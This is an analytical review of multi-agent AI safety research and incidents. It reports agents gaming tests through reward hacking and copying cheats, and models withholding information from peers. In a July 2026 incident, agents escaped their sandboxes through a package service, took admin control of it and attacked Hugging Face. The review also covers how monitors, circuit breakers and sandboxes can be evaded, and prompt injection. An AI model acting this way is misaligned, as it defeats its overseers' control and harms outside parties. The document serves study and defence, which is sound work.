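Gradual progress is mainly a reply to the change-of-conditions argument. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can test their safeguards under nearly the right conditions and revise them between models. Recent pauses suggest that they will stop to do so. After incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, according to Nolan (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and then resumed most of them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes changes Anthropic made within about a month and attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. These pauses also count somewhat against the competition argument,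 since both companies stopped some work despite their rivalry. But a company can accept a pause of a few weeks much more easily than one that would make it lose its competitive position.

Gradual progress helps only if people can see the remaining failures, and checking can fall behind even when progress is gradual. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that Anthropic was creating training environments in the spring faster than it could review them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Its reviewers had also dismissed some real warnings as false alarms. Gradual progress also does little to answer the concern about selection, because the AI in Arbital's example already improves only slightly between patches.

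Hidden failures can often be detected because they leave traces, and this is the most direct reply to the argument about selection. Google could count the hacks its model didn't mention because they were visible in the solutions. Other agents may also report failures, as some did in a Google DeepMind experiment described in Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026). Once developers know which successes are false, they can do a lot about them. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), penalties kept hacking by a small model below 20% without harming its real performance, but every remedy tested needed some ground truth about when the model was cheating.

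Someone also has to find the traces. When Anthropic searched its records for cases of unauthorised access, it missed a set of transcripts and found them only in August. One of these contained a fourth incident, from January, so the evidence had existed for at least six months. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Christiano's story challenges this reply over the longer term, because the AI systems in it end up building and maintaining the sensors. Traces are therefore better protection when agents cannot alter the records.

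More capable models may also be better behaved, which would be another answer to selection. If blocking 90 kinds of failure teaches a model what people object to, it may avoid the other ten as well. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explores having an AI learn from its patches in this way. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) reports evidence in both directions. Training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated matters, and some people, including Yudkowsky, speculated that good behaviour might spread just as widely. But when Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, the model's misbehaviour stayed mostly within graded tasks. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers made the request look like a graded task.

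TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat less than others in tests by the security startup Gray Swan. Such results are weaker evidence against the change-of-conditions argument, which is about conduct outside the tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds Google's model better on everyday safety measures but also much more aware of when it is being tested. If better behaviour reflected what the systems were really trying to do, it would weaken Christiano's version of the competition argument more than Critch's, because an honest agent can still help its owner outcompete everyone who slows down.

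## The view that safeguards must be designed for whole populations of agents

Some researchers expect today's fixes to carry over only in part, because better-behaved agents would not prevent every interaction failure. A safeguard that governs one agent may keep working on that agent but fail to prevent harm that many agents cause together. These researchers therefore want safeguards that govern interactions between agents, such as shared rules, records of who did what, legal liability and financial incentives.

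Suppose a website allows each agent 100 requests a minute. The limit protects the site against one runaway agent, but 10,000 agents could all obey it and still send a million requests a minute. This could happen even if none of the agents were clever or hostile, and repairing any one of them would hardly change the traffic. A cap on total traffic, or a price that rises as the site gets busier, would address the overload directly.

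### Proposals for governing dealings between agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that aligning each agent with its user is not enough, because even capable, aligned agents with very similar goals can produce disastrous results together. Someone could also split a cyberattack into steps and give each to a different model, even if every model had passed its own safety tests.

Some suggested remedies come from finance. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too sharply, as happened in the "flash crash" of 2010, and similar pauses could interrupt agents whose reactions to each other are escalating. For the most important systems, regulators might also limit how many agents interact or stagger the updates to their models. Private companies will probably not build enough of this infrastructure on their own. A communication protocol makes a company's agents more useful,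 so the company has a reason to pay for it, but much of the benefit of an incident-reporting system goes to others.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also identifies two gaps in liability. First, the law often holds people responsible for harm only if they failed to take reasonable care, so perhaps nobody is liable if neither an agent's developer nor its user could reasonably have expected the harm. Second, if several agents contributed, a court has to decide how to divide the responsibility. Joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, could help with this, but only once the law has settled who is responsible for each agent.

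Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the problem to road safety. Much AI safety research resembles driver training, and they want more of the equivalent of traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents. These would link an agent's actions to a person or company, shape its dealings with others, and help detect and undo harm. For instance, a website could give agents a separate entrance. If a malicious message began spreading between agents, the site could close that entrance and keep serving its human customers. Agents could also report incidents involving other agents, which would help with agents that run on private computers, where no company monitors them.

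In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) raise the more distant possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could first emerge from many narrower agents using each other's skills. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task people routinely can. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse the trends, though none could do the whole job. No single developer would then have the whole system to test or align.

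One proposal is to have agents trade inside a controlled market. The idea comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which distinguishes between markets sealed off from the outside world and markets with a permeable boundary. The design has four layers: the market's own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The market's rules would make harmful conduct expensive. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found its conduct malicious or negligent. An agent that filled a shared database with near-copies of existing entries would pay a high fee, because the clutter makes searches less accurate and more expensive for everyone else. If activity rose suspiciously fast, automatic circuit breakers could raise costs for particular agents, slow them down or, in extreme cases, pause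 all non-essential activity.

### Why shared rules might outlast a model

Chan and colleagues say the core ideas of their infrastructure mostly don't depend on how an agent is built. For example, a rule that every payment needs an accountable owner applies to a new model as soon as it tries to pay for something. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a market of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because regulators can observe and restrict transactions without understanding how a model works internally. Brooker's gateway rests on similar reasoning, but it protects one organisation from its own agent, while these rules would cover many owners' agents.

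Liability and bonds also influence agents through their owners. A company can lose money or face a lawsuit whichever model it uses, so it has a lasting reason to choose safer agents and supervise them. However, Chan and colleagues note that it is unclear how reliably agents based on language models themselves respond to legal threats or social norms. A bond deters an agent only if the agent's goals give it a reason to avoid losing the bond.

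Existing institutions may not cope either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* observes that many social processes work only because people are limited in number and ability. A complaints office, for example, can read every letter partly because letters take people time to write. If agents could send it a million convincing complaints overnight, it would need a different procedure.

### Failures that better engineering can and cannot remove

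Shapira and colleagues divide the failures they saw in February 2026 into contingent ones, which better engineering can probably remove, and fundamental ones, which may require a different design of agent. Some problems involve both. For example, an agent named Ash said it would reply silently by email, but it posted the reply in a public Discord channel, revealing that a secret existed. Developers can give an agent a private workspace, but the agent may still leak secrets if it does not keep track of who can see what.

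Their clearest example of a fundamental failure is a language model's inability to tell instructions from data. The model receives its owner's orders, a stranger's message and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, which are small units of text. Nothing in the sequence reliably marks which passages are commands and which are information. An attacker can therefore hide orders in material the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. The clauses in Ash's constitution took effect this way. Checking who sent a message does not remove the weakness, because a genuine sender may pass on a hostile document.

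Shapira and colleagues warn that making agents more capable without addressing the fundamental failures may widen the safety gap. On the autonomy scale they use, which runs from 0 to 5, their agents acted at level 4 by installing software and changing their own configuration, but had only a level 2 understanding. A level 2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks but does not reliably recognise when to hand over to a person. Better tools would let such an agent do more without improving its judgement of when to stop. The warning is a prediction, because the study did not set out to compare weaker and stronger models.

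A system can limit the harm from a flaw that is fundamental to its model. Tomašev and colleagues cite CaMeL, a system in which a separate program controls where data may flow. An attacker may still hijack the model, but it cannot then send data anywhere the program's policy forbids. Somebody has to write that policy, though, and specify who is entitled to what. When agents belong to different owners, no single owner can decide this for all of them, which is one reason to want verified identities and shared rules.

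### What each safeguard relies on

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and examined the conditions that defences rely on. Some need verified identities or complete logs, and others need a fixed membership or an honest majority. A change in the population can remove these conditions even if the defence stays the same. For example, one classical method of group decision-making guarantees a sound result if fewer than a third of the members are faulty, so a group of seven can tolerate two faulty agents. If one of the two adds a copy of itself and the group accepts the copy, three of the eight members are faulty and the guarantee no longer applies.

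The five common safeguards depend on conditions of this kind. They include the agent being unaware of the safeguard, too slow to act before it responds, or acting alone. They also include new identities being scarce, so that one agent cannot easily pose as many, and a barrier that the agent cannot cross or alter. The table lists the main conditions for each safeguard. These are inferences from how the safeguards work, and experiments may prove some of them wrong.

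| Safeguard | What it relies on | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Scarcity of identities; the agent's acting alone | One operator opens many accounts, or many agents each stay under the cap |
| Kill switch | The agent's slowness; its acting alone; a barrier around the switch | The harm is done before anyone reacts, other agents continue the work, or the agent disables the switch |
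| Sandbox | A barrier; the agent's acting alone | The agent finds a gap, or an agent outside does what the one inside cannot |
| Identity scheme | Scarcity of identities; a barrier against forgery | One owner registers many agents, or an agent uses a stolen identity |
| Monitoring | The agent's ignorance; its slowness; its acting alone | The agent avoids what the monitor looks for, outpaces the reviewers, or splits the work with others so that each part looks harmless |

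A barrier is the only safeguard that can hold regardless of what an agent knows or how fast it works, and only if it has no gap the agent can find. Other safeguards rely on agents being ignorant, slow, alone or limited to a few identities. Ignorance and slowness will probably disappear as agents become more capable. The other two limits depend on how many agents there are and how they are connected, so they can disappear even if the models do not improve. For example, a company that replaces one agent with a thousand copies weakens its rate limits and monitoring.

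Some proposed remedies again work only while agents don't know what triggers them. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below fixed thresholds, for instance by spacing out their transactions to avoid a circuit breaker. They therefore recommend hidden and changing triggers, similar to those in financial audits. But agents that shared information about which actions led to a halt might work out the triggers.

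### Building the institutions and keeping them honest

Most of these institutions do not exist yet, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures still need development. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) lists stability among interacting agents as one of the newest principles in agent governance, and concludes that no single party can put the necessary system-wide measures in place. It does describe some working controls, however. Anthropic limits how many agents can run at once in a session and how far they can delegate work, and Tencent Cloud runs each agent on its own operating-system kernel so that a failure does not spread to others on the same machine.

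These controls apply within one provider's system. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) treats open networks separately. Agents in an open network come from many developers and have no common control system, so the network needs shared protocols, registration, vetting and governance instead.

Some infrastructure would help even if few people adopted it, and Chan and colleagues give the example of tools for undoing an agent's mistakes. But an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, and a dominant company might profit from an ID system that does not recognise its competitors' agents. Safety checks also take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues want agents with safety certificates to command higher prices, which would offset this disadvantage.

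The history of online certificates is discouraging. Chan and colleagues recount that TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy practices, often made no checks. They also cite evidence that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

A bad rule can also last. Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce routes for traffic, but the protocol has no way to verify them. In 2008 a Pakistani provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally took it offline worldwide. A verifiable version exists, but adoption has been slow. Changing a shared protocol is hard because switching may bring no benefit until enough others do it too. A poor standard for agents could similarly outlast many generations of models.

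Agents and their owners could also game the institutions. An owner could use fake identities to build a good reputation, or flood regulators with false incident reports. An agent might manipulate the AI overseer that decides whether it loses its bond. Human reviewers offer limited protection, since many agents could produce more decisions than people have time to check. Enforcement also needs central infrastructure, such as a register of identities. Anyone who took control of it, whether a powerful company or the agents themselves, could switch off the safeguards or turn them against others.

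Tomašev and colleagues rely on several layers of defence so that one can catch what another misses, but this works well only if the layers fail largely independently. If four layers each missed 10% of attacks independently, one attack in 10,000 would get through, compared with one in ten if every layer missed the same attacks. Agents and overseers built on the same model may well share weaknesses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that collusion undermines safety schemes in which one AI system checks another, and in early 2025 it found very few studies of how well such schemes resist collusion.

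## Whether more capable agents fail in the same ways

Each of these remedies assumes something about why agents fail, so whether it works on more capable agents depends partly on whether they fail for the same reasons. In experiments so far, more capable models get confused less often, but they are not reliably more cooperative or honest. How a developer trained a model seems to affect its cooperation and honesty more than how capable it is.

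### A game in which helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests whether agents help each other when they have no reason not to. Ten agents, all running the same model, work for an imaginary company for twenty rounds. The company's 100 pieces of information start out divided among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit any task it can complete. A public directory lists who holds what. There is no penalty for sending a piece, and the sender keeps its own copy.

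An agent earns money only from the tasks it submits, so sending information doesn't affect its own earnings. Its instructions tell it to cooperate and maximise the earnings of the whole group, so it should answer every request. This makes cooperation about as easy as it can be, unlike in most games about cooperation, where a selfish player gains by refusing to help.

Perfect play is simple. Agents ask for everything they need in one round and submit the finished tasks in the next. Ten agents with two tasks each can finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in the whole game. A program that followed this policy averaged 204, slightly more because information spreads as agents share it.

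None of the eight models matched the program. Their scores ranged from 6% of the ideal for GPT-4.1-mini to 79% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while o3-mini, a smaller and less capable model, reached 50%. Across all eight, the correlation between score and general capability, as measured by people's votes on the website Chatbot Arena, was 0.16, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

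With only eight models, this is weak evidence that capability and cooperation are unrelated. A correlation would have needed to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the study could easily have missed a moderate positive or negative one. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is more informative because it persisted across repeated runs, and one such pair is enough to show that a more capable model can cooperate much worse than a less capable one.

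### Separating unwillingness from incompetence

An agent has a competence failure if it doesn't ask for what it needs or doesn't submit finished work, and a cooperation failure if it could share what it holds but doesn't. Both lower the score, so Yadav and colleagues separated them by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent every request the agents needed to send, and the agents had to answer. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents had to ask for the right things and submit their work.

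In the normal game, o3's agents completed 34 tasks, or 17% of the ideal. When software made perfect requests for them, they completed 31, or 15%, so poor requests cannot have been the main problem. When software did the sharing instead, they completed 194, or 95%. The model could evidently work out what it needed, ask for it and submit the result. In the normal game, it didn't get the answers it needed from the other agents, which were also o3.

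The table shows results for all eight models. The first three columns of figures give the score as a percentage of perfect play. The last two show how much two fixes, a written protocol and a small payment for sharing, changed the number of completed tasks in the normal game.

| Model | Normal game | Software asks | Software shares | Effect of protocol | Effect of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
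| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +2% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | +6% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +25% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +99% | +75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +21% | +10% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +64% | +20% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem to o3. It did well when software made requests on its behalf but badly when it had to make them itself, so it would share but did the rest of the job poorly.

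The agents' private notes support the view that o3 withheld information on purpose. About 39% of o3's notes contained phrases about withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and the agents had nothing to gain from bargaining.

The evidence that o3-mini withheld information is weaker. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests, which Yadav and colleagues treat as evidence of withholding. But in the normal game it had answered about 95% of requests, and almost none of its notes mentioned holding anything back. The software sent requests to every listed holder in every round, so the number of messages may have confused o3-mini's agents. Even o3 had problems besides withholding, since it failed to submit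 more than half of the tasks it could have completed in the normal game. The test therefore shows which side of the exchange failed, but not always why.

### Which fix helped which models

The protocol told agents to request everything they needed, send information to those who asked for it and submit tasks as soon as they could. Under the payment scheme, an agent earned $1,000 for each piece of information it shared, a tenth of what it earned from a task. Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack competence, while payments help those that withhold information.

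This fits o3 well, since the payment nearly tripled its output while the protocol raised it by 83%. It also fits GPT-4.1-mini, which struggled with both sides of the exchange and gained three times as much from the protocol as from the payment, though it completed only 19 tasks. It fits GPT-5-mini less well, because that model appeared to withhold information but gained more from the protocol. The protocol helped more than the payment for every model except o3. One likely reason is that the protocol also told agents to share, so it could correct some unwillingness as well as confusion.

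Some early fixes, such as the reworded email instruction in the February 2026 study, resemble the protocol. Clearer instructions of this kind raised o3 from 17% to 31% of the ideal, and the payment raised it to 49%, but it reached 95% when software did the sharing and the agents had no choice. This gives some support to Brooker's view that a system should enforce what matters from outside the agent, although a company cannot automate every helpful act as easily as a lookup.

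A third fix hid the other agents' earnings, in case comparing earnings was making the agents competitive. GPT-4.1-mini's output doubled, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%, perhaps because it had been using the information to coordinate. Sonnet's results varied a lot between runs, so the fall may be partly due to chance, but a fix that helps a weak model could still hinder a stronger one.

When the number of agents rose from ten to twenty, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from submitting almost every task it could complete to submitting 73% of them, and DeepSeek-R1's total output did not rise. The models had not changed, which supports the view that population size can cause failures by itself.

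### When helping has a price

Helping others usually means giving something up, and economists study this with the public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The pot grows, and the players divide it equally, including those who gave nothing. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping its own tokens and still taking a share of the pot. Economists call this free-riding.

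In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a version of this game for fifteen rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens a round, and the pot grew by 60%. If all seven shared one pot, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it put in. The instructions explained the rules but gave no goal.

In this study, free-riding meant contributing five tokens or fewer. Four ordinary chat models, including GPT-4o, never did this. OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did it often, at rates of 69% for o1-mini and 51% for o1-preview. But more reasoning didn't always reduce cooperation. As o3-mini's reasoning setting rose from low to medium to high, its free-riding rate went from 7% to 0% to 30%, while its average contribution rose from about 9 tokens to 11 to 13.

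Among newer models, the difference in cooperation between reasoning and chat models has largely disappeared. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games, including the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. The newer models nearly always made the selfish choice, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Every agent had instructions to maximise its own points, so the newer models followed their instructions better than GPT-4o did. Agents that work for different owners may well receive similar instructions, and following them better would make the agents less cooperative with each other.

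Tewolde and colleagues then added rules that give selfish players a reason to cooperate. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing, so a player always scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. If both players sign a contract that makes a lone defector give the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2. A selfish player will then cooperate whatever the other does.

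Contracts brought the agents 80% of the way from universal selfishness to full cooperation, compared with 7% in the unmodified games. The agents proposed the contracts themselves and voted on which to use. They reached about 70% when they could hand their decision to a mediator, which chose according to who else had done the same, and 59% when they played repeatedly against the same opponents.

Reputation was much less effective. Agents that changed partners every round but could see each new partner's recent choices reached 32%. When they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners, they reached 23%, though the two results are too close to be sure that the extra information did harm. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these rules can sustain full cooperation between rational players under suitable conditions, so the differences come from how the models play. The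 reputation results suggest that a visible record alone may not do much to encourage good behaviour, although designers of agent identity schemes often hope it will.

The most encouraging evidence for governing agents through institutions comes from a simulated market in which users gradually switched to whichever model earned the most. Cooperation almost vanished without added rules, but rose to 99% or more with contracts, mediators or repeated play. GPT-4o earned the least under both contracts and mediators, so this kind of safeguard may work better on capable agents than on weak ones. However, the game enforced every contract automatically, and outside a game an agent might find it easier to hide a breach than to keep its promise.

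A remedy that works well on people, such as punishment, can fail on LLM agents. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used simulated agents to repeat a public goods experiment in which players could pay one token to take three from another player. In the original experiments with people, this option raised final-round contributions from about 3 tokens to 15. Among the simulated agents, it lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. At three of the six sizes, agents tended to punish the members who had given the most. The largest model leaned towards punishing those who gave least, but this did not make its agents give more.

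All of Teo's models came from one fairly small family, Qwen 2.5. The software also recorded any reply it couldn't read as a decision not to punish, so the agents may have punished more than the results suggest. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the best current models. Contracts may have done better because a contract fixes the penalty in advance and applies it automatically, whereas punishment depends on each agent picking the right target.

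### From games to working agents

These games isolate one choice at a time, which makes their results clear but limits how much we can learn from them about deployed agents. The players see the rules and usually the exact payoffs, and they cannot break into the scoring system or create extra copies of themselves. A deployed agent may have to guess what its owner wants, and it can often do many things that nobody listed. A model may also have read about the prisoner's dilemma thousands of times in training and play the textbook answer, but behave differently in an unfamiliar negotiation. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that this familiarity is one reason the models did best in that game.

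Several of the models are also old. GPT-4o, o1-mini and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024 and o3 from spring 2025, and developers have since replaced them several times. The results are good evidence that a more capable model does not necessarily cooperate better, since one counterexample is enough to show this. They are not evidence of how often current agents withhold information from other agents.

Tests with realistic office work avoid some of these problems. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 580 tasks in areas such as email, calendars and customer service, using three frameworks that companies use to build agents. The best combination of model and framework got only about 75% right. The agents worked alone, so the test covers the confusion that causes many interaction failures but not the interactions.

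Stronger and weaker models tended to fail differently. More than half of the failures of GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro came from leaving out a necessary step, such as checking a calendar for conflicts before creating an event. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max the share was under 40%, and they more often repeated calls or, in DeepSeek's case, used the wrong tool. GPT-OSS-120B was an exception, because it was one of the weakest models overall but its failures resembled those of the strongest.

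These figures are shares of each model's failures, and the stronger models failed less often overall. Combining the shares with the failure rates shows that Claude Opus 4.5 repeated calls or chose the wrong tool about half as often as DeepSeek-V3.2. But it left out necessary steps nearly as often, and GPT-5.2 Pro did so more often. Greater capability seems to have removed much of the visible confusion but very few of the omissions.

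Many early safeguards look for an action that shouldn't happen, so they can miss an agent that skips a step it should take. OpenClaw's loop detector, for instance, counts repeated actions, so it wouldn't detect an agent that goes ahead without finishing its checks, as Microsoft's did.

Naik and colleagues compared adding safety instructions to the prompt with using checks outside the agent, which examined each proposed tool call and could send it back with corrections. The instructions raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 5.5 points, but the three strongest models gained less than half a point or got slightly worse. The checks, one of which looked specifically for missing steps, improved every model's score, by 2.8 to 7.7 points. With the checks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 30 of the 151 tasks it had previously failed and failed 2 of the 429 it had previously passed.

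The instructions carried over poorly to stronger models. The outside checks did better, but four fifths of Claude's failures remained. The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain because a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, helped write the tasks, ran the checks and graded the results. It may have approved corrections partly because they matched the answers it would have produced. Most of the authors also work for Vectara, which sells one of the three frameworks.

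### Cheating that spreads between agents

Ash passed on its constitution out of confusion, but more capable agents can spread bad behaviour even when they know the rule against it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated anyway. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated,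 compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Some teams began cheating in the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy. In that round, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this largely to one sentence in the instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The explanation was accurate, but it weakened an explicit rule. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

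Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows teammates both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Rejecting it removes the permission but leaves the working code for them to read. Removing rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better, though Vaid has not tested this.

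Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the record had no labels and included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on agents reporting each other, because an automatic check can accept a cheat long before another agent notices it.

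Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which one planted agent always cheated and each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule.

In 84 trials where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat, it never copied the cheat and always reported the faulty test, so a capable model need not fail in this way. But results for one model may not apply to related models. Vaid notes that in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

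The experiments probably overstate how often cheating would spread in ordinary work, because every problem was impossible to solve honestly and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Real incidents are also hard to interpret. Agents at OpenAI shared exploits with each other during the attack on Hugging Face, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that they probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers may have encouraged them without changing what they were inclined to do.

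Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, hypothesises that training agents to work in teams may have taught them to go along with their peers, including peers that misbehave. If so, this failure could become more common as developers train agents for larger teams, even while the agents make fewer mistakes of their own.

### Whether the strongest models cheat least

Recent tests give some grounds for optimism. In Gray Swan's December 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model, according to TechRadar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. These are among the most capable models available. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports much higher rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

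Whether a model cheats seems to depend on its developer's training as well as its ability, since OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that prompt injection attacks succeeded only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time against two of Google's Gemini 4 models.

Other tests give different cheating rates and less sign of a trend. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 again did well, cheating 11% of the time. The next best model cheated 39% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear relationship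 between capability and how often models tried to cheat, and attributes much of the difference between models to how developers trained them.

AISI adds that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because a more capable model may find ways to cheat that do more damage or are harder to detect. Low rates are also a concern, according to Gray Swan, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that met 1,000 opportunities would cheat about eight times.

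Low cheating rates are also less reassuring in a team. If each of 100 agents had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on a task, the chance that at least one would cheat would be about 55%. With a 4.1% chance each, it would be more than 98%. Models also respond differently to a teammate's cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time Vaid showed it an accepted cheat, whereas a single accepted cheat raised cheating by GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%. A company that combines several models would therefore have to test them together, because their individual cheating rates could badly understate the team's.

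## Whether sandboxes hold when agents work together

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents that it had not meant to work together. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages from inside their sandboxes, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had just repaired the service that earlier agents had used to exchange messages, but the fix held for only about two days.

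OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning on behalf of METR and Redwood Research.

### The test and its isolation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent had to attack a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. The agent's instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out attacks.

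Each agent ran in its own sandbox without direct internet access, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with each other. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that supplied software packages and could fetch new ones from the internet. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called this setup a "highly isolated environment", but the package service connected every sandbox to the others and, indirectly, to the internet.

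About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to persist at long tasks and collaborate. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Some agents had large enough budgets to work for days.

No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some were probably impossible because the flag could not be reached through the specified flaw. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to probe their sandboxes. An agent that stopped when it got stuck would have had much less reason to look for a way out of its sandbox.

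### The repair and the new channel

The trouble had started in May, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Other agents found these notes and added their own, and by the end of the month some were also using the service to reach the internet. In late June, agents gained administrator control of the service. On 4 July they used it so heavily that it stopped working.

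OpenAI took the service offline the next day. It blocked the flaw behind the takeover, withdrew a password that the agents had shared, limited the requests they could make, and moved the service to a newly built copy, which erased the agents' messages. The table combines OpenAI's times with those that Wijk and colleagues reconstructed.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 July, 01:16 | OpenAI brings the rebuilt service online |
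| 6 July, 12:56 | Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it fail |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | An agent reaches a public website |
| 8 July, 16:01 | An agent first writes to what becomes the new message board |
| 8 July, by 17:00 | Other agents are exchanging messages elsewhere in the service |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts a request for help on the new board |

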